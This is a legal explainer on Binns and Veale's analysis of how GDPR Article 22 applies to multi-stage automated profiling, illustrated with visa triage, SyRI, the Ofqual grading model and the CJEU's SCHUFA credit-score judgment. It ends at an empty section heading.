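# Binns and Veale's "Is That Your Final Decision?": multi-stage profiling and Article 22 of the GDPR

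## The rule on automated decisions and how it was read before 2021

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine how Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to multi-stage profiling, and they raise five complications. Article 22 is the European Union rule that restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In multi-stage profiling, several automated steps, often mixed with human ones, together lead to an outcome for a person.

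### Article 22 step by step

Under the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, the data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller has most of the duties. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

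Article 22(1) gives the data subject the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" that person. The GDPR does not define a decision, solely automated processing, or either kind of effect. Before 2021 the main official guide to these terms was the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, revised in February 2018 as WP251rev.01. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by ending a contract, denying housing benefit or refusing entry to a country. A similarly significant effect is about as serious but does not change a legal right, and the Working Party listed decisions on credit, jobs, health services and university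 admission as examples. An advert for a mainstream fashion shop would not normally have such an effect, but repeated adverts for high-interest loans might if they were aimed at someone in financial trouble.

A controller may still make a solely automated decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards;
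- the data subject has given explicit consent.

"Necessary" is a narrow word here. If the controller could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means, the contract exception fails.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the data subject obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. The controller must also tell people that it makes such decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. Under Article 22(4), even a decision that fits an exception may use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions, only with explicit consent or for reasons of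 substantial public interest with a basis in law. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases.

If a decision is not solely automated, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does. Any controller that profiles people needs a lawful basis, must act fairly and openly, must collect no more data than it needs, and must consider accuracy at every stage from collection to the use of the finished profile. Data subjects can ask to see the inputs and the profile, have errors corrected and, in many cases, object to the profiling. The Working Party concluded that when one organisation builds a profile and another uses it, the data subject can exercise these rights against both. The controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of the risks, before it evaluates people systematically and extensively as a basis for significant decisions. This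 duty covers decisions "based" on automated processing, even if they are not based "solely" on it. Outside Article 22, however, a person does not have the specific right to have a human review the outcome and to contest it.

### From the French Act of 1978 to the 1995 Directive

The rule is much older than the GDPR. France's data protection Act of 1978 barred courts from basing any appraisal of human conduct on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. Government bodies and private firms faced a milder rule, which barred only decisions based *solely* on such processing. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, adopted the milder rule in Article 15.

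*Minding the machine* (2000), the early study of that article by the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, recounts how the European Commission's reasons for the rule changed somewhat during drafting. In 1990 the Commission feared that powerful institutions would make decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow" and leave that person no influence on the result. By 1992 it also worried that a computer's output looks objective and indisputable, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The word "solely" is least suited to this case, in which a human is present but defers to the machine.

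Article 15 required member states to grant people a right but left them some choice of form. Norway gave individuals a right to invoke, while Belgium enacted a prohibition. In either form, the rule applied only if all its conditions were met, which is why Bygrave compared it to a house of cards. One condition, which is not in the main wording of Article 22, was that the processing had to be intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct.

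For multi-stage profiling, the least certain term in the rule is "decision". Bygrave observed that plans, suggestions, advice or a mapping of options can lead to a formal decision or prevent one, and can be hard to distinguish from the decision itself. He therefore read the word broadly, so that an organisation could not escape the rule by labelling a step "advice". But a decision did have to bind its maker to some degree, in the sense that the maker was likely to act on it. He also read "solely" loosely, so that a decision carrying a person's signature still counts as automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result beforehand.

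That is sensible, but Bygrave offered no measure of how binding an automated output must be. A clerk who follows an automated ranking nine times out of ten is bound by it to some degree, but it is unclear whether that is enough. Practice didn't supply a measure either. *The European Union general data protection regulation*, a general survey of the law, describes Article 15 as a "dead letter" and offers little more hope for Article 22, because much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition.

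### The 2018 guidelines

Article 22 speaks of a "right", which could mean that it applies only when a data subject invokes it. The Article 29 Working Party settled this old argument, as far as guidance can, by reading the article as a general prohibition that binds the controller from the start. Recital 71 states that such automated decisions "should be allowed" in the excepted cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The consent exception would also make little sense if Article 22 were only a right to object, since nobody can consent and object to the same processing. An objection would presumably trigger human intervention, which the contract and consent exceptions already guarantee, so those exceptions would be redundant. The European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, takes the same view, as Mireille Hildebrandt noted in her 2022 Jotwell review of Binns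 and Veale's article, and the EU Court of Justice later confirmed it.

The difference matters in practice because people often do not know that a computer has scored or sorted them, and a right that they must invoke is of little use if they do not know it applies.

The Working Party interpreted "solely" in a way meant to stop controllers from avoiding the rule by adding a human for show. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

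The Working Party's main example is an online loan application. In one version, a computer produces a profile and a human decides whether to lend. In the other, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives the answer without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Each version has one model, at most one human and one final decision, and applying the test means examining what the human did, if anything, when that decision was made.

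Many real processes have no such clear final step. An algorithm may choose which cases a human reviews, or how closely the human reviews them. People may also supply judgments before the model runs but have no control over its output. The guidelines address this only briefly. Controllers should record how much humans are involved and at what stage, but the Working Party did not specify which stage would suffice.

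One of the Working Party's examples suggests the opposite. An employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and uses fully automated means to sift out the irrelevant ones before making a short list. The Working Party discussed this sift under the contract exception, which makes sense only if the sift is already a decision under Article 22, whatever humans later do with the remaining applications. Yet elsewhere in the same document, the Working Party treated a final decision as outside the rule if a human reviews the automated recommendation and takes other factors into account. It did not explain how the two positions fit together.

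### Three systems that did not fit

**Visa streaming.** The Society for Computers and Law reported that from 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gave every entry visa application a red, amber or green risk rating. This was triage, meaning automated sorting that determines which path each case follows. The immigration minister, Caroline Nokes (2019), defended the "streaming tool" in the House of Commons as an automated flowchart of yes-or-no questions. She said it was used only "to allocate applications, not to decide them", and was "not automated decision making", because an officer assessed every application on its merits. She also said that the tool indicated how much scrutiny an application needed and set the requirements for managers' checks on officers' decisions.

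Nokes's defence is fair by the guidelines' test. Officers could grant a red-rated application, and she cited a 2017 inspection report on the Croydon and Istanbul operations in which over 51% of applications streamed for further scrutiny ended in a visa. By her figures, about nine in ten of all applications in 2018 did. The two figures cover different offices and periods, and a working tool would send weaker applications to closer scrutiny, so the gap doesn't prove that the rating influenced officers' decisions, though it doesn't rule that out either.

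The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaigning charity, maintains in EachOther's *Digital hostile environment* that a red rating from the Home Office's visa streaming tool significantly reduced an applicant's chances compared with an equivalent applicant rated green. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), its legal case also alleged a feedback loop, in which applicants of "suspect" nationalities were refused more often and officials then used those refusals to justify keeping the nationality on the suspect list. The chief inspector of borders had feared in 2017 that the tool could become a de facto decision-making tool, as Smith Stone Walters' *Visa applicants at risk of 'bias'* (2019) reports. The Home Office scrapped it in August 2020, before the judicial review took place, and no judge ruled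 on whether a red rating was itself a decision. JCWI had in any case argued discrimination and irrationality, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020).

The Dutch *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) linked government files to find possible benefit fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. Participating bodies, such as the tax authority and municipalities, first chose a risk model together with the social affairs ministry. A foundation called the Information Bureau then replaced names with codes, combined the data and ran the model. It restored identities only in the cases the algorithm marked as suspicious and passed those to the ministry, which examined them further by a secret method. The result was a risk report, a notice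 that someone was worth investigating. Any decision to stop a benefit came later, often from a different organisation.

Several civil society groups sued. They argued that submitting a risk report was already an Article 22 decision, that merely removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention, and that the recipients' own assessment did not fix the problem. The state denied that any automated decision took place, and added that the exceptions would cover it if one did. The Hague District Court (2020) held that a risk report had no legal effect but did have a similarly significant one, even though it did not always lead to an investigation and could not be the sole ground for a sanction. Authorities could store the report for two years, use it for up to 20 months and notify police and prosecutors on request, possibly without the person ever knowing. An intermediate step could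 therefore have a significant enough effect for Article 22. The court gave no opinion on whether the step was a solely automated decision, because it could resolve the case under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It struck down the SyRI legislation on that ground, largely because the system was too opaque to check.

**Exam grades.** When the pandemic led to the cancellation of England's 2020 school exams, the exams regulator Ofqual designed a model to standardise grades. Ofqual (2020) described the process in a privacy impact statement. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For each school, the model then predicted a spread of grades from past results, adjusted for the earlier attainment of that year's students. Exam boards laid the teachers' ranking over the predicted spread and read off the grades. If the model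 allowed a class two A grades, the two students at the top of the ranking got them, even if the teacher had put down five students for an A. (Schools with few entrants followed different arrangements.)

Ofqual maintained that the grades were not based solely on automated processing, because teachers had supplied the estimates and rankings, and exam board officers would review the results before signing them off and could reject them. It added that it profiled schools, not individual candidates. This argument stretches the guidelines' test a long way. The teachers knew the students and exercised real judgment, and their rankings helped to shape the grades, but they did this before the model ran and had no power over its output. Exam board staff had that power but did not know the students, and they reviewed only the model's results by subject, some schools' outcomes and any anomalies, which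 falls far short of considering all the relevant data on each student.

Commentators disagreed with Ofqual at the time. IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy* treats the grades as the outcome of a computer algorithm and Article 22 as the relevant law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) predicted that the courts would settle the matter. But students received the higher of the standardised grade and their teachers' grade, which left little reason to litigate.

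## The 2021 article: five ways a multi-stage process unsettles the rule

By 2021 lawyers had written a great deal about Article 22 but little about processes with several stages. Binns and Veale argue in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that the stages of such a process can affect different people in different ways, which makes Article 22 hard to interpret. They work through stylised examples based on real systems.

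Binns and Veale contrast multi-stage profiling with "single-step automated decision-making", in which a computer processes the data and produces a decision. In *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (2023), Davis and Schwemer quote Binns and Veale's explanation that human intervention and significance can be "stratified by stages or by particular decision outcomes". For example, a human may check every refusal but no approvals.

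Some of these systems only support a human decision. Palmiotto's (2024) study of automation in migration and asylum, *When Is a Decision Automated?*, cites Binns and Veale's example of an employer who scores job candidates but does not use the score to sift them. The score is "one source of information amongst others under consideration". A triage system does more, because its sorting determines "the future decision pathway that the case continues along", though a human may still decide the case at the end.

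Sometimes this hardly matters. After Brexit, the UK had to process millions of applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and an automated system assigned the applications to caseworkers, sending more complex cases to more senior officers. Palmiotto does not count this as a solely automated decision, because a caseworker decides every application. The European Commission regards such systems as low risk because officials can redirect a misrouted case by hand, but this assumes they notice the mistake. Palmiotto draws a comparison with hospital triage, where a patient who needs urgent care can come to serious harm if given a green code instead of a red one.

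### A worked example

The recruitment example below is this reference's own, not the article's. An employer receives 1,000 applications for 50 posts, some permanent and some temporary. A model rejects 600 applicants, and no recruiter sees their files. It sends the other 400 to recruiters, who read every file carefully and make all 50 appointments.

| What the model did | Applicants | Did a recruiter consider them? | Could they still get a permanent post? |
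|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected them | 600 | No | No |
| Put them on the temporary track | 250 | Yes, for temporary posts only | No |
| Put them on the permanent track | 150 | Yes | Yes |

Of the 1,000 applicants, 850 had lost any chance of a permanent post before a human opened a file, though the employer can truthfully claim that humans chose everyone it hired. How many applicants Article 22 protects depends on how one reads the rule.

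### Selective automation

Binns and Veale's first complication is that a process may have adequate human input overall and still give some data subjects none. The legal question is what "solely" describes. If it describes the recruitment process as a whole, the employer can reasonably argue that Article 22 protects nobody, because its recruiters read 400 files and made every appointment. If it describes what happened to each person, Article 22 can protect the 600.

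The wording of Article 22 supports looking at each person separately. The right belongs to "the data subject", and the decision must affect "him or her". A recital can't override the article it introduces, which weakens any argument an employer might base on Recital 71. That recital gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, and the employer might say that its own practice includes plenty of human intervention. It would also be odd to call human involvement meaningful for 600 people whose files nobody opened.

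The person-by-person reading has the awkward result that Article 22 covers only some applicants, although the same model applies the same criteria to everyone, and nobody knows which applicants are covered until the model has run. Spot checks can also divide people whom the model treated alike. If recruiters review a random 30 of the 600 rejections and confirm them all, those 30 people have had human consideration and the other 570 have not. The check is useful quality control, but it does nothing for the 570 as individuals. If "solely" described the whole process, though, the employer could cite the same check to argue that none of the 600 had any protection.

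Governments have deliberately built selective automation into their systems. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, is designed to issue an authorisation automatically if a search of databases, a watchlist and risk indicators finds nothing. If there is a hit, officials in a member state process the application by hand. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate similarly automates the approval of straightforward family immigration and citizenship applications, while caseworkers assess the rest. In both systems, every application decided without human consideration is granted, which raises the question, discussed below, of whether Article 22 covers favourable decisions.

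### Where the decision lies

The second complication is the meaning of "decision". Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", so the term probably covers more than a formal final ruling, but the recital provides no way to distinguish a decision from a step that merely prepares one. Binns and Veale left the question open, writing that there seemed to be "no easy answers to this quandary in case law or regulatory guidance" (quoted in Davis and Schwemer).

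In the recruitment example, one could say that the employer made a single decision about whom to appoint to its 50 posts. On that reading, the recruiters made the decision, the model only prepared the pool, and Article 22 protects nobody. One could also say that the employer made 1,000 decisions, one about each applicant, in which case the model's rejection was the final decision for 600 of them, with no human involvement. A broader reading would treat the sorting of the other 400 into tracks as a "measure" too, so that every applicant was the subject of an automated decision before the recruiters started work. Even then, the decision may not have affected all of them seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

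Changing the software slightly makes the decision even harder to identify. Suppose the model rejects nobody and instead ranks all 1,000 applicants. The recruiters read from the top and stop after 400 because they have enough good candidates. The same 600 applications go unread, but the employer can now say that the recruiters, not the model, chose the cutoff. This makes no practical difference to the applicant ranked 401st. The recruiters knew nothing about that applicant when they stopped, so it's hard to see how they made a decision about that applicant specifically. A definition of "decision" that covered the rejection but not the ranking would mostly lead employers to switch to ranking.

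### Potential or realised effects

Binns and Veale's third complication is whether the significance of an automated step depends on its potential effects or only on its actual ones, since the same step can be serious for one person and trivial for another. Article 22 covers a decision that "produces" legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" someone, and the present tense fits a test of actual effects. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines point towards a test of potential effects. In Palmiotto's summary, a decision qualifies if it has the *potential* to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices.

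If potential effects count, Article 22 covers all 1,000 applicants, including the 150 who did best, because the model could have rejected any of them. If only realised effects count, it covers the 600, and perhaps also the 250 if losing the chance of a permanent post is serious enough, which it isn't for someone who only wanted summer work. A stricter test of realised effects would cover only those who would have got a job without the model. That is at most 50 people, because there are only 50 posts, and nobody can name them without running the whole recruitment again.

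One practical reason to look at potential effects is that Article 22 is a prohibition, so the employer must know before it runs the model whether an exception applies. It must also tell all applicants about the automated decision, not only those who turn out to be seriously affected. But almost any software could seriously affect someone. An email filter, for example, can put a job offer in the junk folder. A test of potential effects therefore needs a threshold of likelihood, which Article 22 doesn't contain.

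**Favourable decisions.** If Article 22 covers only bad outcomes, it does not apply to the automatic approvals in ETIAS and Norway, however little human involvement they have. Binns and Veale argue that it covers good outcomes too, citing a parallel rule for police and criminal justice authorities. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU, 2016) requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that produce "an adverse legal effect" or significantly affect the person, unless the law authorises them. The GDPR, dated the same day, has a nearly identical rule without the word "adverse". Binns and Veale infer that the GDPR covers effects "regardless of their valence", whether good or bad. Palmiotto accepts this and concludes that Article 22 applies to automated approvals of visas, residence and citizenship.

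The argument is good but not conclusive. Lawmakers do not always draft related laws with such care, and the credit example in Recital 71 is a refusal. In the Directive, "adverse" qualifies only the legal effect, not "significantly affects", so the contrast is stronger for a legal effect such as a residence permit than for a place on a short list. The guidelines somewhat support the argument, because their list of legal effects includes "entitlement to" a social benefit as well as denial of one.

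Perhaps few people would want protection from a favourable decision in a single-step process, but in a multi-stage process it is often unclear whether a decision is favourable. The employer might write to the 250 applicants on the temporary track to congratulate them on reaching the next round. If Article 22 covered only adverse decisions, they would first have to show that this promotion was really a rejection, whereas on Binns and Veale's reading they would only have to show that it significantly affected them.

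### Options closed before the human arrives

The 250 are also the clearest case of the fourth complication, in which an earlier automated step rules out an outcome even though humans have input later. The recruiters who read their files were competent, considered everything in them and were free to say yes or no, but they could not offer a permanent post.

Whether that human involvement was meaningful depends on which post one considers. It was meaningful for the temporary post, since the recruiter really did decide whether to offer it to each person. It was not meaningful for the permanent post the applicant could have had at the start, because a computer alone had refused it before the recruiter was involved. If one considers the permanent post, the number of people with a claim to protection rises from 600 to 850. The guidelines' test, whether the reviewer has the authority to change the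 decision, does not settle the point, because the recruiters had authority over only the temporary post.

The employer could let recruiters move people between tracks, which would be an improvement if they used the power. But a recruiter with 250 files marked "temporary" has little reason to ask whether one belongs elsewhere, and may not know why the model put it there. In her Jotwell review, Hildebrandt connects this with automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. She warns that presorting in systems few people see may deprive those affected of two things Article 22 calls for, human judgment and an effective chance to contest the result.

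In her example, software infers how much a person is willing to pay, and humans use the inference in decisions on insurance, housing, credit or recruitment. No option is closed, because the human can depart from the inference, and Article 22 does not apply, because a human makes the final decision. It is hard to say how much influence of this kind should count as foreclosure. A rule limited to absolute bars would be easy to apply, but an employer could escape it by adding an override that nobody uses.

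### Attention to the final step

Binns and Veale's fifth complication is that people who concentrate on the last step of a process may overlook how much the earlier steps matter and what legal status they have. This is broader than foreclosure, which is about outcomes that a person can no longer reach. Hildebrandt thinks the fifth complication may be the most significant, because earlier automated decisions shape the options that the final decision-maker sees.

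The wording of Article 22 encourages this focus by referring to a decision "based" on processing, which implies that the two are different things. Davis and Schwemer give the example of a bank that monitors transactions for money laundering and then blocks one, where the monitoring is processing and the block is the decision. If that division is always right, upstream steps never fall under Article 22, and only the GDPR's general rules govern them. The rival reading is that an upstream step may itself be a decision, with its own effects on people.

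In the recruitment example, an auditor who looks only at the recruiters will find that they hired one in eight of the people they considered and recorded their reasons. If the model had rejected nearly every applicant over 50, the auditor could easily miss it, because those applicants never reached the recruiters.

Upstream steps can also cause harm regardless of the final outcome. Palmiotto describes a system that the Home Office has used since 2019 to detect sham marriages by sorting engaged couples into green and red categories. After a high-risk rating, officials could interview the couple, visit their home and delay the wedding by up to 70 days. They interrupted ceremonies to ask about couples' sex lives. If a couple went through this and then married, the final outcome was favourable, so a review of final outcomes would find nothing wrong. Even so, Palmiotto does not regard the rating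 as a decision under Article 22, because an official formally has discretion over whether to investigate. This follows the conventional test, but it puts a lot of weight on the official's discretion even though the rating prompted the investigation.

The Dutch court in the SyRI case found another way to examine an upstream step. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the court did not rule on Article 22, but treated the risk report's significant effect, and the report's inclusion in a register, as relevant to whether the legislation violated the right to private life. This worked because the defendant was a state, so a rejected job applicant could not bring the same claim against a private employer.

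The applicant could fall back on the general rules of the GDPR, but Hildebrandt points out that the patterns a model uses often come from other people's data and describe a group, so they may not be anyone's personal data. The applicant can ask for the information the employer holds about her, but it may not include the pattern that led to her rejection. In Hildebrandt's account, Article 22 is meant to address this gap, which reopens whenever an upstream step falls outside the article.

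### Clear, fair and consistent interpretations

Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will find it difficult to distil "clear, fair and consistent interpretations" of Article 22 for many realistic contexts. The recruitment example suggests why it is hard to achieve all three qualities together. A rule based only on who made the appointments is clear, but it leaves 600 people with no protection. Asking what each applicant lost would be fairer, but the answer depends on how a recruitment that never took place would have turned out. Treating every automated sort as a decision would be consistent, but it would also cover a good deal of harmless software.

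Binns and Veale may be a little too pessimistic about the simplest cases. A court would not need a complete theory of multi-stage profiling to find that a computer alone rejected the 600. The 250 are much harder cases because a human did consider them, as are cases where a score influenced the decision without ruling out any option.

Hildebrandt agrees with Binns and Veale's diagnosis and considers what it means for accountability. She describes a disconnect between how upstream automation can affect people's rights and the protection Article 22 offers them. She suspects that drafting compromises produced the article's obscure wording, which may undermine the "practical and effective" protection that the European Court of Human Rights expects rights to provide. She also praises Binns and Veale for staying out of the long debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. As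 she reads them, the answers depend on the circumstances and on the GDPR's aims, notably people's control over their data and the accountability of controllers.

On that approach, the employer in the example should answer for the whole process it designed, including the 600 rejections, not just for how well its recruiters behaved. That approach is harder to apply when another company builds and runs the model, because that company can say it only supplies scores, while the employer says its own staff make the decisions. Hildebrandt saw this gap as the key issue in the *SCHUFA* case while it was pending. The EU Court of Justice later held in that case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

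She also warned the lawmakers then drafting rules for AI that if their definition of AI excluded deterministic systems, which follow fixed rules and do not learn from data, the new laws would miss many of the tools that shape human decisions. The Home Office's visa streaming tool, which its minister described as a flowchart, was apparently one of them.

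## Scholars and the EU Court on where the decision lies, 2022 to 2025

Binns and Veale pointed out that several steps in a multi-stage process could count as "the decision", but did not choose between them. In 2023, while the *SCHUFA* case was still pending before the EU Court of Justice, Davis and Schwemer argued that a recommendation, ranking or score can itself be a decision under Article 22, even if a human makes another decision later.

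### A broad reading of "decision"

Davis and Schwemer use the example of LEGALESE, a search tool that finds past cases similar to the one an official is deciding, such as a welfare benefit claim. On the usual reading, Article 22 does not apply if the official does more than rubber-stamp the computer's output.

The dictionary sense of "decision" doesn't settle whether that reading is right. Bygrave described deciding about a person as adopting an "attitude, opinion or stance" towards them, and distinguished this from steps that only prepare or support a decision. Davis and Schwemer accept that as a starting point, but they take the wording of Recital 71 as a sign that lawmakers wanted a broad meaning. They also argue that, because the article's purpose is to protect fundamental rights, it would be absurd if an organisation could escape the rule by adding a human who makes no practical difference.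 They expected the Court to close this loophole because it had nearly always favoured data protection over business or security interests. This was more a prediction about judges than an argument about the text, but it proved correct.

One objection is that this reading makes the word "solely" redundant. Courts presume that lawmakers chose each word for a reason, and lawmakers presumably chose "solely" to exclude processes with real human involvement. Davis and Schwemer reply that the word still applies to each decision separately. Article 22 may therefore cover an automated score, because no human took part in producing it, even though it does not cover the human decision that follows. In the recruitment example, Article 22 would cover the model's choice of track if the effect on the 250 applicants on the temporary track was serious enough, but not the recruiters' later choices among them.

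This keeps a role for the word "solely", but nearly every output that a computer produces unaided now passes that test, so the requirement of a significant effect becomes almost the only limit. Davis and Schwemer see an advantage in no longer having to ask whether human oversight was "meaningful", a test for which they think the 2018 guidelines gave no justification. But someone still has to find out what the humans did, because a score's effect on a loan applicant depends on how the bank's staff use it. Davis and Schwemer themselves say that the automated contribution grows as the human one shrinks.

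### The *SCHUFA* judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. Its scores assume that a person will behave as others with similar characteristics have. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

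OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA. OQ then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice (the CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU considered each condition of Article 22(1) and ruled in December 2023 that it could.

The Court also relied on Recital 71 in holding that the concept of a "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. It devoted one paragraph to the condition that the decision be solely automated. All sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated in its question. The Court did not ask what bank staff did because it was now examining the score rather than the loan, as Davis and Schwemer had proposed.

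The CJEU considered the bank's conduct under the last condition, a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that the score affects the person at least significantly, and that where it plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing it is itself a decision. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), finds it curious that the Court discussed the lender's reliance on the score under effects, since one would expect that reliance to explain why the score is a decision.

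The Court also argued that there would be a gap in protection if the score were only a preparatory step and the bank alone made the decision. OQ could not demand the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could demand it from the bank if the bank's refusal was automated, but the bank generally would not have it. Two companies could thus avoid the rule by dividing the work between them.

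The Court therefore held that automated credit scoring falls under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship with the person scored.

### Separate duties for the agency and the lender

The ruling makes this kind of scoring by SCHUFA unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's provision on credit scores was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. It added that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if the provision was not enough, and that even a valid national law could not authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general rules.

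The judgment did not decide whether the bank's refusal was a second automated decision. If software turns down everyone below a cutoff, the refusal presumably is one, and the bank needs its own exception. Legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that the rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person at the bank really deliberates before deciding on the loan. That is right for the bank's own decision, but it doesn't necessarily exempt the agency, because an employee can read the whole file and still give the score the most weight. The Advocate General, the Court's adviser in the case, considered the score a decision even though, on Davis and Schwemer's reading, the human input at the bank could reasonably count as meaningful.

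An Austrian case from September 2025 shows how the duties of a credit agency and a company that uses its score can differ. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes a consumer who applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the contract and then rejected it within about a minute, after using a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority found that no human was involved in the rejection and that both companies had made automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier's decision was necessary for entering into a contract. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so the authority barred it from calculating scores about the consumer for automated decisions without consent. It also found that both companies had breached their transparency duties.

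This result is odd because the energy supplier may automate its refusals, but the agency may not supply the score they depend on. The contract exception leaves some room for another view, because it refers to a contract between the data subject and "a data controller", which need not mean the controller that makes the decision. KSV1870 could have argued that the consumer's proposed contract with the energy supplier was enough. But "necessary" is a strict test, and it would be strange for an agency to gain permission from a contract it knows nothing about.

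### The ruling and the five complications

Selective automation mattered less in *SCHUFA* than one might expect. The CJEU relied on the general pattern that low scores usually lead to refusal, and did not ask whether anyone at the bank had read OQ's application. A person with a low score therefore does not have to prove that nobody opened her file. But suppose bank staff approve one in fifty applicants with the same low score. Her score usually leads to refusal too, but the Court did not say whether she has the same protection as the applicants who were refused.

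The ruling is clearest on where the decision lies. One process can contain more than one decision, and a company can't avoid Article 22 just by calling its part preparatory. Replacing a model that rejects applicants with one that ranks them would do little to help an employer avoid Article 22 if its recruiters simply read from the top of the list. But the case concerned two separate organisations, and the argument about a gap in protection depends on that. The Court's reasoning on the three conditions would still fit an employer that runs its own model, but the gap argument would be much weaker because the employer already holds the information an applicant would want.

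OQ had been refused a loan, but the Court treated the production of the score as the decision, and at that moment no bank had refused anything. The Court relied on the score's likely effect rather than a realised one, so "almost all cases" works as a rough threshold of likelihood. The Advocate General went further, writing, in Davis and Schwemer's translation, that a negative score can by itself restrict a person's freedoms or even stigmatise them. The Court did not adopt that point or discuss someone who receives a bad score but never applies for credit.

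The Court looked at what banks did, not what they could do, when a score closed off options before a human was involved. A bank officer presumably could lend to a person with a poor score, but that made no difference if officers hardly ever did. An override that nobody uses is therefore a weak defence. Cases where a score only narrows the options are harder. A low score might lead to a higher interest rate instead of a refusal, or to the temporary track instead of the permanent one. The words "establish, implement or terminate" are wide enough to include a contract's terms as well as its existence, but the facts before the Court concerned refusals.

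The last complication was that attention to the final step distracts from the earlier ones. *SCHUFA* shifts attention back one step, to the score, but not to the data and models behind it. The score's status also still depends on what happens after it is produced.

### How much reliance is enough?

The CJEU used "draws strongly" in its formal holding and "determining role" in its reasoning, and the two phrases differ slightly. A lender that gives a score half the weight in its assessment draws strongly on it, but the score may not play a determining role, because the other half can outweigh it. The finding about "almost all cases" satisfies both wordings, so the Court did not need to say which one governs a closer case, and it gave no percentage.

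A percentage would not show how heavily a bank relies on a score anyway. Suppose that two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At the first, software refuses them on the score alone. At the second, staff check income, debts and savings, and usually find that the applicant can't afford the loan. To tell the two apart, regulators would have to give the 98 refused applicants a good score, leave the rest of their files unchanged and run the process again. If the first bank now lent to 90 of them and the second to 5, only the first was relying heavily on the score. This test would be fairly easy to run on software but much harder to run on human staff.

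Palmiotto welcomes the judgment but makes a related criticism. She regards *SCHUFA* as clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, and she expects "determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere. National courts and regulators already examine more than how often the human agrees with the output. They ask whether the human considered other evidence and had the training and authority to depart from the output, and they look at reporting lines, chains of approval and internal policies. This is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on facts about the organisation using the score that the supplier may be unable to access.

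Genicot thinks this makes the test hard to apply. The same score may count as a decision at a bank that applies it mechanically but not at one that treats it as one factor among several. Yet the agency has to inform people before it processes their data, so it must know in advance how clients, including employers and insurers, will use the score. He credits Binns and Veale with this timing problem. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision as one remedy. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

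Treating every score as a decision would be simple, but the American law is a duty to disclose, whereas Article 22 is a prohibition. Agencies would therefore need an exception even for scores that clients barely look at. An agency could instead require clients by contract to state how they use scores, and could audit them. The Austrian order against KSV1870 more or less presupposes such an arrangement, because it bars scoring for automated decisions and the agency can only comply if it knows which clients make them.

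### Chains of suppliers

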